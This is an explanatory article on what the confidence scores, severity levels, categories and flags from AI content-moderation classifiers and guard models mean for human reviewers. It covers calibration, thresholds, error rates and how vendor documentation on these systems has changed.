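# Risk scores and violation categories from AI safety pipelines, and what they tell a human reviewer

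## What a flagged item looks like when it reaches a reviewer

A safety pipeline is a series of automated checks that content goes through before a service allows it, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. Social networks run these checks on posts, comments and videos, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and replies. There is too much content for people to read all of it, so software checks it first and reviewers see only a small part.

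An item that reaches a reviewer comes with safety metadata, the structured fields that the pipeline attached to it. These usually include a yes-or-no flag, one or more violation categories such as harassment or self-harm, and at least one number. Any such number may be called a "risk score", which can be confusing because it may represent the model's confidence, how harmful the content would be, or a mixture of the two.

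### One message, one record

Suppose a member of a neighbourhood forum writes: "If Dan blocks my drive again I'll put a brick through his windscreen." The forum's rules forbid threats against people or their property. (The message, the forum and all the figures attached to them are invented.)

Before the post appears, the forum's software passes the text to a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories. For each category in the forum's policy, the classifier returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means greater confidence that the post belongs in that category. The brick post gets 0.86 for threats, 0.31 for harassment and 0.01 for self-harm. The classifier also returns a severity score from 0 to 7, which rates how harmful the post would be if the category applies. The post gets a 4.

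The software then compares the confidence scores with thresholds, which are cut-offs that someone at the forum chose in advance. The forum has two for threats: a score of 0.70 or more flags the post, and a score of 0.95 or more blocks it. This post scored 0.86, so the software flags it, holds it back and escalates it, which means putting it in a queue for a person to review. At 0.40 the software would have published the post immediately, and at 0.97 it would have blocked it, in both cases without a moderator seeing it.

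Real services divide items between automatic action and human review in much the same way. TikTok's *Content moderation* describes an automated system that lets a video through if it finds no violation, removes it if confidence is high, and otherwise passes a suspected violation to the safety team. Platforms can also set up this split themselves with Coop, an open-source moderation tool from the organisation ROOST that lets them write rules with several conditions. ROOST's *User Guide* explains how those rules check every submitted item and then either act on it or send it to a human queue. User reports feed the same queues, so an item can reach a moderator without a high score.

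The moderator who opens the brick post sees something like this:

| Field | Value | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "If Dan blocks my drive again…" | Gives the reviewer the content to judge |
| Violation category | Threats | Points to the rule that the post may break |
| Confidence score | 0.86 | Expresses how strongly the model holds that the category applies |
| Severity score | 4 of 7 | Rates how harmful the post would be if the category applies |
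| Flag | Yes | Records that the confidence score reached the threshold |
| Model version | forum-filter 3.2 | Identifies the classifier that produced the scores |

The flag carries the least information of these. Scores of 0.71 and 0.94 produce the same "yes", and the forum could also flag the post for harassment by lowering the harassment threshold to 0.30, with no change to the post or the classifier.

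A reviewer needs to know the model version to compare one score with another. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint, a service that classifies text and images, and warns them that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. A score of 0.86 from last spring may not mean the same thing as a 0.86 from this week. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google does not change the configurable filter for its Gemini models after releasing a model version, and any change comes with a later version.

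### Three questions inside one number

The moderator has to find out whether the brick post breaks the rule on threats, how bad the violation is if it does, and whether anybody is actually going to throw a brick. The record contains a number for each of the first two questions but no information about the third.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines probability as the model's confidence that content falls within a harm category, and severity as the size of the potential harm "should the content be harmful". Friendly insults can get a high probability and a low severity, while a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence can get a low probability and a high severity. In one sample record from Google, a blocked response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content, which counts as high, and a severity score of 0.43, which counts as medium.

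Not every service gives both a probability and a severity rating, or acts on both. OpenAI's moderation record has confidence scores but no severity field, although some of its category names indicate severity ("violence" has a subcategory for graphic violence). The filter described in Google's *Safety settings* blocks content based on probability alone, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that the content is severe. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might well get the higher probability, though many readers would think the second is worse.

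Scores are even less informative about real harm. OpenAI gives the example of a single frame from a war film, which gets a violence score above 0.8. The score is correct because the category covers depictions of violence, but the frame puts nobody in danger. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for.

OpenAI's reviewers treat the risk of violence as a separate finding from a policy violation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when the pipeline flags a ChatGPT conversation, trained reviewers ask whether the activity violates policy "and/or" indicates that the user may carry out an act of violence. They look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because a message that seems harmless alone can look different as part of a series. If the person who wrote the brick post has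 posted about Dan's car every night for a month, those posts matter a great deal to the third question, but the record contains none of them.

The term "severity" can be confusing because companies define it differently. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, written for users of its content filter, ties severity to the consequences of showing the flagged content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides which posts its human teams should see first based on severity, how fast a post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. But Meta explains severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline. That is much closer to the third question than to the second, even though "severity" is the name of the second.

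Some pipelines combine confidence and severity into one number. Suppose the forum rescales severity from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by confidence. A near-certain but trivial insult might get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a doubtful bomb threat might get 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This is a defensible way to order a queue, since the product roughly estimates expected harm if both inputs are sound. But it is close to useless to the person who has to decide, because the two items get the same score even though the insult needs a glance and the bomb threat needs someone's full attention.

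### Counting the errors

Even on the first question, a classifier flags some harmless posts and misses some violations. Suppose the forum's staff carefully read 100 posts, decide which ones break the rules, and compare their decisions with the classifier's flags.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

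Three measures come out of this table, and each divides by a different total.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are violations: 16 of 24, or about 67%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that get flagged: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- **The miss rate** is the share of violating items that do not get flagged: 4 of 20, or 20%.

The first two rates are easy to confuse. "The filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts" and "a third of the filter's flags are wrong" describe the same eight posts, though they sound like results from different filters. The gap between the two percentages widens as violations become rarer. Here one post in five is a violation, which is a high share. With fewer violations, precision would fall even if the other two rates stayed the same.

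A reviewer sees only the posts in the "flagged" column. After a few weeks they will have a fair sense of precision, because they keep seeing false alarms, but they won't be able to judge the miss rate. The four missed posts went straight onto the forum, and the reviewer won't learn about them unless a user reports them or someone samples the unflagged posts.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the forum raises it so that the software flags 12 of the violations and only 2 of the harmless posts, precision rises to 86% and the false-alarm rate falls to 2.5%, but the miss rate doubles to 40%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed violation does. It may be one for spam, but probably not for threats of violence. The table also treats the staff's verdicts as correct, though careful people often disagree about whether a post breaks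 a rule.

### Who reads these records, and what they decide

Platform moderators are the most familiar reviewers. In Coop, a moderator opens a queue and gets the oldest job first. According to ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*, the screen shows the item, who reported it and why, the account behind it, other content from the same user, and the text of the policy. The moderator can ignore the report, move it to another queue, or take any of the actions the platform has set up. One standard option sends the job to a special queue for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse. Managers can hide drastic actions, such as permanent bans, from the people who do the first sorting. Coop never gives two moderators the same job, which saves work but means a job gets a second opinion only if somebody asks for one.

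Meta planned to use outside moderation firms less and rely on more advanced AI systems, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* lists some work that people still do, including deciding final appeals against disabled accounts and informing law enforcement when the law requires it.

At AI companies, the reviewer is more often a member of an enforcement team, and the flagged item is a conversation or a whole account. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a case, escalate it for closer study or ban the user. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the police received over 200 referrals from OpenAI between July and September 2026. In less serious cases, the company can issue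 warnings or limit sharing. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff weigh factors including legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past violations, so they consider the user's history as well as any classifier result for the latest message. Users can appeal the decision.

Developers also read the records, typically in bulk. A developer who builds an app on somebody else's model sets the thresholds and decides what happens to an item that crosses one. OpenAI advises developers to start with the flag, then use the categories and scores for logging, routing, audit trails or human-review queues. It also tells them to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Google lets developers switch off automatic blocking and still receive the ratings, so they can apply their own rules. Developers often make these choices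 before the first item arrives, and the choices determine which items a reviewer sees.

### What could show whether the numbers deserve trust

Whether anyone should rely on the 0.86 attached to the brick post depends on what the score is supposed to mean and whether it matches that meaning in practice. Providers' technical documentation can establish the first but not the second. Probability theory gives the limits on what a reviewer could infer from a flag or a score, given the error rates and how common violations are.

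Benchmark tests compare scores with known answers, so they can check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 really are violations, but only for the material in the test. Human labellers supply the known answers, and studies of how often they disagree indicate how reliable those answers are. Researchers also replay old review queues to find out whether a given escalation rule would have sent the right items to people.

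None of that shows how a reviewer uses a score. Researchers test this in experiments by varying what people see and measuring how their judgements change. Records from systems in use, including a court case, involve real users and consequences, so they come closest to the moderator's actual situation. They are also the hardest to interpret, because there is rarely a matching set of cases that reviewers judged without a score.

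## How a model turns text into a score

The 0.86 for threats on the brick post could have come from several different methods. A classifier might compute it directly from the text, or a chatbot might write "0.86" when prompted to rate its confidence. The two scores look identical in the record, but they measure different things, and different choices by developers raise or lower them.

### One output for each category

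Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the design behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They took a small GPT model already trained to predict ordinary text and replaced its last layer with eight separate outputs. Five cover broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three cover especially severe subcategories, such as sexual content involving minors.

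The raw output for a category is a logit, a number that can lie anywhere above or below zero. The usual way to squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 is the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5. For the brick post, a logit of 1.8 for threats would give 0.86, −0.8 for harassment would give 0.31, and −4.6 for self-harm would give 0.01. Each logit goes through the function separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.18.

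During training, the software compares each score with a human label, 1 for a violation or 0 for none, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The score therefore estimates how often people applying that policy labelled similar texts as violations. It doesn't measure severity, because a clumsy threat and a horrifying one are both labelled 1. The horrifying one may still score higher, but only because it is easier to recognise.

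A model's scores depend heavily on which texts were in its training set. Violations are rare in real traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts, so people labelling random prompts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. The team used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose what people label next. It chose some items at random, some because they had high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a test of this method, about 40% of the selected items violated at least one category, compared with 3.4% of random items.

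This is a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, but it produces a training set with far more violations than live traffic contains. Unless someone corrects for the difference, scores on live traffic are likely to be too high. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of moderation models from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a change in the opposite direction. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples in an evenly balanced training set, the model moved some borderline items from "unsafe" to "safe".

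Synthetic training examples also affect the score. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write posts about self-harm because they had too few real ones. An early version of their classifier also gave a high hate score to the bare phrase "black women." To correct this, they added 69,000 curated examples, many built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled the sentence hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object such as a "black blanket". Average precision on hateful content, a measure of how well the scores rank violations above harmless items, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

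A high score can depend on very little of the text. The same team deleted words from training examples as long as the score stayed above 0.8, and the average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, but in some of the others a full stop contributed to the score. The classifier also tended to treat "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful.

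OpenAI still works in much this way. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuing loop of real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic examples.

### Reading the score off a single word

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and it outputs its classification as text. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before producing each token, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's guard model to begin every answer with the token "safe" or "unsafe", so that software could use the probability of that first token as the score.

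Suppose the logit is 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

score = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. A model may have several tokens for the same verdict, such as capitalized and lowercase versions, so the formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each verdict's tokens before dividing.

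This score compares the probabilities the model gives to "unsafe" and "safe" as the start of its answer, and ignores every other word. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.0082 and "safe" 0.0018, the score is 0.82, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

*ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's guard models, has a formula that can deal with this. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates a policy, and LL stands for the logarithm of each answer's probability:

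score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

This is the ordinary softmax when T is 1 and α is 0, the settings used in the paper's own tests. Raising α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when neither answer was likely. At α = 0.1, the two tiny probabilities above would give 0.52. T is the temperature, which stretches or compresses the gap between the two answers. The earlier example scores 0.82 at T = 1 but 0.68 at T = 2, with the same text and model. On the forum, that change would move a post from above the 0.70 threshold to below it.

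Scores of this kind are often very close to 0 or 1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an extreme case from models that check evidence rather than moderate content. In an audit of verdicts from two of these models, the losing answer had a median probability of about one in ten billion. The forum holds posts that score between 0.70 and 0.95 for review, and a model like that would score almost no posts in that range. Its developers could recover some of the differences between scores by recording the log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.999999 both round to 1.00, but their log-odds are 9.2 and 13.8.

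The labels matter as much as they do for an ordinary classifier. ShieldGemma's labels came from a majority vote of three raters, so an item that split them two to one got the same label as one they all agreed on. For much of Qwen3Guard's data, the team had several other Qwen models vote on the labels, using a small set of human answers as a reference.

The policy in the prompt also changes the score. When training Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues sometimes took an example, removed every category it violated from the model's instructions, and relabelled it "safe". This trained the model to judge only by the categories it is given. If the forum left threats out of its list, a low score for the brick post would be correct.

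Because training rewards a single word, the model can also learn shortcuts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fed prompts to guard models a little at a time and found that the phrase "credit card details" could dominate the verdict, and that moving the phrase could reverse it. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and if it were "safe", then puts the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities through a sigmoid. Every word of the judged text then contributes to the score. Reading the score as the probability that the text is unsafe assumes that safe and unsafe items are equally common, which is rarely true of live traffic.

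### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also ask a general-purpose model for a number. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models decide whether to flag an item, then state their confidence from 1 to 10, which Hu rescaled to 0 to 1. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) asked 14 leading models to state the probability that a comment was toxic.

The answers to these two requests mean different things, even though the requests sound the same. In Hu's test, a 9 out of 10 means the model is confident in whichever choice it made, so a high number means low risk if the model chose to leave the item alone. In Yadav's test, a high number always points towards toxicity. If a pipeline stores either number under "confidence" without the verdict beside it, a reviewer could easily misread it badly.

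The model generates the number as text, so it may not match the probability the model gave to its verdict. The wording of the request and the scale can both affect the number, and a scale with only ten possible answers gives a coarse score. Some services don't reveal token probabilities, which leaves developers with no alternative to stated confidence. Hu, for example, could get only a verdict and a stated confidence from OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. But stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model Hu ranked.

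### Writing an analysis before the verdict

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they label content. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two such models, which reason from a policy the developer supplies. The developer can also set how much reasoning they do.

A score read from the verdict token now measures only how likely the word "unsafe" is after this text and this particular analysis. If the analysis has concluded that the brick post is a threat, "unsafe" is nearly certain to follow, even if the case was close. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that when a language model is used as a judge, the verdict token only repeats a decision the model has already written out in prose, so a near-zero probability for another verdict doesn't show that the model never considered it.

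One remedy would be to run the model many times and use the share of analyses that end in "unsafe" as the score, so 7 out of 10 would give 0.7. But *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that when one such guard generated fresh chains of reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, and 7.8% on images. Most items would therefore still score close to 0 or 1.

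The model's decision may even come before its written analysis. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports an experiment that used a simple classifier to read a guard model's internal state as it wrote. The classifier's score for "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the verdict. The paper attributes this partly to training, in which developers reward these models for reasoning that supports the correct label and so teach them to make the reasoning and the verdict agree. A reviewer can use the written analysis as a list of points to check in the content, but it is weaker evidence of why the model decided as it did.

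### Severity learned from graded examples

Before a model can produce a real severity level, someone has to define the levels and collect examples of each. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) did this for chatbot responses on 11 topics. Level 0 is safe and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. For invasion of privacy, discussing the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4.

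Few ready-made examples existed, so the team used models to rewrite harmful responses at each of the four severity levels, and people selected the ones that fitted. The team then used these examples to train a separate text generator for each level. Each new response was labeled with the level of the generator that wrote it, without another human check. People checked all 988 examples in the test set.

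The resulting number identifies the written description that the response most resembles. The scale is ordinal, meaning that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 4 isn't twice as harmful as level 2, and a pipeline that divides the level by 4 and multiplies it by a confidence score treats the steps between levels as equal. Training also ignores the order of the levels, because it rewards the model only for giving a high probability to the correct one. It therefore penalizes mistaking a 4 for a 1 no more than mistaking it for a 3.

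Yin and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary guard score could stand in for severity, and found that it could not. For both Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every harmful severity level. Among 279 prompts that had several responses of different severity, ranking the responses by probability gave the wrong order for 56 prompts with Llama Guard 3 and 80 with BingoGuard.

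A severity field can also reflect disagreement about where the line between safe and unsafe is. Qwen3Guard has three severity levels, which are safe, controversial and unsafe. The middle one is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. To find examples, the Qwen team trained pairs of models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and labelled an item controversial when the two disagreed. A controversial item therefore isn't necessarily half as bad as an unsafe one.

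### Many small questions about one item

Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and asked it ten questions at once about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and attacks on identity, and the other three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

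The answers can serve as ordinary category scores, but Yadav also used them to measure doubt. The simplest measure uses only the main question. If its probability is p, the doubt is 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 at either end. The second measure takes the six kinds of toxicity, computes the entropy of each answer and averages them. Entropy is also highest for an answer of 0.5:

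entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose a sarcastic comment scores 0.96 for toxicity overall, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02 on the six narrower questions. The first measure of uncertainty gives 0.08, which suggests a clear case. The second gives 0.67, because three of the six narrower scores are at or near 0.5.

A high value on either measure means that the answers are borderline, not that the comment is dangerous. Whether that is useful depends largely on the choice of questions. On Yadav's main dataset, the average over the six kinds of toxicity was fairly good at finding comments that had divided human raters. The same calculation on the other three questions did little better than chance, and on hate-speech data from another platform, even the six-question version lost its advantage.

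### Where the category label comes from

When a model has one output per category, the record lists every category whose score reaches its own threshold, so a post can have several labels or none. At thresholds of 0.70 for threats and 0.30 for harassment, the brick post gets both labels.

In other systems, a higher score for one category means lower scores for the rest. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks a response while it is being written uses a softmax across all its categories, so their scores must add up to 1 and the highest one can supply the label. If the top two categories scored 0.45 and 0.40, the label would name only the first and hide how close the second was. The Qwen team also trained the category output only on items labelled unsafe or controversial, so it still produces a top category for a harmless text, but that category means very little.

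After "unsafe", Llama Guard generates a second line listing the categories it finds violated. The score from the first token applies to the overall verdict and doesn't indicate confidence in any category on that line. To get a score for threats alone, a developer has to run the model again with threats as the only category in the prompt.

According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the taxonomy, definitions and thresholds in the developer's own document guide the model's classification. An editor who splits one clause of that document into two can therefore change the labels on later items without anyone changing the model.

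Category names don't mean the same thing in every system. A threat of physical violence falls under violence in the policy that Markov and colleagues used, under harassment in ShieldGemma's, and under "Unethical Acts" in Qwen3Guard's. Categories can overlap within one policy too. GPT-4 also marked 76% of the hate-speech examples as harassment when the ShieldGemma team tested it on their categories.

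### One score for a conversation or an account

A reviewer often sees a single score that combines several classifier scores, most commonly by taking the highest. Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the overall score when they compared Llama Guard with other services, and the ShieldGemma team did the same with its own models. *ReGA* (2025) applies the rule to conversations, counting an exchange as safe only if both the user's prompt and the completed conversation are classified as safe.

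Checking a response as it appears has a similar effect. Na's guard, ResponseGuard, scores the answer so far after every sentence and stops it the first time the score reaches the threshold, whatever would have come next. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. The whole response then takes the category of the second token, even if most of it is about something else.

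*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a system that estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to become unsafe. It does this by sampling ways the answer might continue. If 6 of 20 continuations were unsafe, the risk score would be 0.30, even if the text so far were harmless.

A guard model can instead read a whole conversation at once, which lets it use context, but only up to a length limit. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Software has to shorten a longer history or split it into chunks, and splitting it again raises the problem of how to combine scores.

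The maximum works well for catching a single serious message, but it produces more false alarms as the amount of text grows. Suppose the forum flags an account if any of its messages reaches the threshold, and 1% of harmless messages do so by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmless account with n messages gets flagged is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Harmless messages from one account | Chance of at least one flag |
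|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. A talkative member who never breaks a rule is almost certain to get flagged eventually, while someone who joined yesterday to make a threat has a much shorter record. In practice, the classifier's mistakes aren't independent. A nurse who often writes about injuries may trigger the same false alarm every week, while most other members never trigger one. That lowers the share of harmless accounts that get flagged, but the same people get flagged repeatedly.

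The forum could raise the threshold for accounts with long histories. To keep the chance of a false flag at 1% over 100 messages, it would need a false-flag rate of about 0.01% per message, and a threshold that high would miss many real threats. Averaging the scores can also hide a threat. If 99 messages score 0.02 and one threat scores 0.98, the average is 0.03.

If the forum required three flagged messages out of 100 to flag an account, the same 1% error rate would lead it to flag about 8% of harmless accounts instead of 63%. That rule might be reasonable for insults, where a pattern matters more than any one message, but it would work poorly for threats, because someone who posts about the brick once and then carries out the threat would never reach three.

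## What providers say their scores mean

A reviewer can rarely inspect the model that produced a score, so the provider's documentation is usually the only explanation of what the score means. The documentation is good evidence of which fields exist and what each setting does, because developers build software on it and tend to notice mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because the provider is describing its own product and seldom publishes the supporting data.

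OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the filters on Google's Gemini models and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety do similar jobs, but a reviewer who switched between them would have to relearn what nearly every field means.

| | OpenAI moderation endpoint | Google's Gemini filters | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 13 | 4 that Google Cloud customers can configure | 4 |
| Confidence | 0 to 1 for each category | 0 to 1, plus four named levels | None |
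| Severity | None | 0 to 1, plus four named levels | 0 to 7, or a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6 |
| Yes-or-no result | One flag overall and one for each category | A "blocked" marker on a category | Depends on the customer's threshold |

### How OpenAI's description of its scores changed

Six of OpenAI's thirteen categories are broad: harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other seven are narrower versions of these, such as "harassment/threatening" and "self-harm/intent". Some boundaries are easy to get wrong. Hate has to target a characteristic such as race, religion or disability, so OpenAI counts hateful remarks about chess players as harassment.

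In its early documentation, OpenAI called its moderation API's category scores raw scores and warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The passage still appears in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on a forum for machine learning students.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows why its scores should not be read as probabilities. *Create moderation*, a reference page for developers, gives the scores of an older model, text-moderation-007, for the sentence "I want to kill them." The model gave it 0.52 for harassment and 0.57 for threatening harassment. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so its probability could not be higher than that of harassment.

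In September 2024 OpenAI released a new moderation model, built on GPT-4o, and made a much stronger claim about its scores. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says the scores now "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies, and that OpenAI expects them to be "significantly more consistent" across future models. This amounts to a claim of better calibration, but the announcement gives no figures for how often items with a given score turned out to be violations.

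The current guide has neither the old warning nor the 2024 claim. OpenAI now defines each score as the model's confidence "that the input contains content in the category". Other companies still repeat the stronger claim. For example, the *OpenAI Moderation* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a toolkit that connects to the endpoint advertises "calibrated scores".

OpenAI has also changed what it says the scores measure. The early documentation described confidence that content violates OpenAI's policy, while the current guide describes confidence that it belongs in a category. A score of 0.86 for violence therefore indicates a strong match with OpenAI's description of violence, but a moderator still has to decide whether the forum's own rules prohibit the post. A news report about a stabbing, for example, contains violence, but few websites forbid such reports.

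### What OpenAI's accuracy figures measure

In its June 2026 document for developers, OpenAI gives one accuracy figure for each category, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. To draw the curve, testers gradually lower the threshold and record precision and recall at each step. A classifier that ranks every violation above every harmless item gets an area of 1.

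Suppose the forum's staff sort six posts from highest to lowest score and get this order: violation, harmless, violation, harmless, harmless, violation. If the threshold is just low enough to catch one violation, precision is 1 out of 1. If it is just low enough to catch two, precision is 2 out of 3, and if it is just low enough to catch all three, precision is 3 out of 6. The average of these three values, 0.72, is a standard estimate of the area.

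AUPRC depends only on how the scores rank the posts. If the forum's software halved every score, a post that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4, but the AUPRC would still be 0.72. So even a perfect AUPRC doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

These are OpenAI's results for text:

| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Sexual/minors | 0.872 |
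| Violence | 0.875 | Violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| | | Self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Illicit/violent | 0.725 |

Every subcategory has a lower result than its parent category. Threatening harassment, probably the closest match for the brick post, has the lowest result of all 13. Its 0.637 means precision averaged about 64% across all levels of recall.

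AUPRC depends on how common violations are in the test data as well as on the classifier, so these results alone don't show that the model is much worse at recognising threats than sexual content. If the forum's staff added a copy of each harmless post to their six posts, with the same score as the original, the AUPRC would fall from 0.72 to 0.61 with no change to the classifier. A classifier that ranked items at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of violations. A result of 0.637 would therefore be impressive if 5% of the test items were violations and poor if 60% were. OpenAI doesn't give this share for any category in the document, and the narrower categories may have lower results partly because they are rarer.

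OpenAI also doesn't say which data its figures come from. It names five test sets, including its own public one and collections of tweets and Reddit comments, but gives a single result for each category. The document is dated June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024, so the document contains no evidence about newer kinds of content.

OpenAI's public test set has other problems as a basis for these figures. OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) describes a file of examples (1,680, going by its name) labelled for only 8 of the 13 categories. Threatening harassment isn't one of the eight, and the 2026 document doesn't explain where the labels for that category came from. The definition of violence has also changed since 2022, from content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates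 suffering to any content that depicts death, violence or injury. An ordinary scene from a war film fits the current definition but probably not the old one.

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported that the new model did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, which must mean all but one. The largest gain was in Telugu, at 6.4 times the old result. If that figure refers to AUPRC, the measure used in the accompanying chart, the old model can't have scored above about 0.16 for Telugu, because the maximum is 1. The test set was deliberately hard, but a moderator who relied on the older model's scores for Telugu posts may have learned very little from them.

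### Zeros, flags and missing scores

OpenAI's *Moderation* shows the full output for a single frame from a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the endpoint flagged an image for violence at 0.35. If the same version of the model scored both images, the threshold for violence is at or below 0.35 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38.

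A user asked whether to allow flagged images that score below 0.5. Someone replied that OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds and that they aren't 0.5. That rule might still be sensible for a site that often shows weapons or skulls, but only if it has been tested on the site's own images, because 0.5 has no special status in OpenAI's system.

A score of zero can also mean that the model didn't check for a category. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, including both harassment categories, both hate categories and sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits an image with no text, all seven get a score of 0, according to OpenAI's guide. A moderator could easily mistake that for a clean result. This mistake is most dangerous for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child abuse images to this endpoint, and offers approved organisations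 a separate classifier for them.

An unchecked category doesn't always get a score of exactly 0. In the war-film record, harassment has a score of 0.0012 and threatening harassment has 0.0022, although both are text-only categories and the input was only an image. A separate field reliably shows whether a category was checked by listing the types of input its score applies to. That list is empty for all seven text-only categories in this record. If a review screen leaves out the field, a moderator can't tell an unchecked category from one where the model found nothing.

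According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since June 2026 developers have been able to request moderation scores together with a chatbot's reply. They get one set for the user's message and another for the reply, so a reviewer needs to know which set contains the flag. A flag on the reply doesn't prove that the chatbot helped with something harmful, because refusals can trigger flags too. If either check fails, an error message replaces its scores, and software that converts missing values to zero would make the failure look like a safe result. When an app displays a reply as the chatbot generates it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, and the user may already have read it.

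### The same sentence under two versions

An older copy of *Create moderation*, OpenAI's reference page, shows scores from an earlier model, text-moderation-001, for the same example sentence, "I want to kill them." That model, which had no harassment categories, flagged the sentence for violence at 0.92 and for threatening hate at 0.41. The later model, text-moderation-007, scored it only 0.02 for threatening hate and flagged it for violence and both harassment categories. A platform that counted hate violations across this upgrade could have recorded a fall even if what its users wrote hadn't changed.

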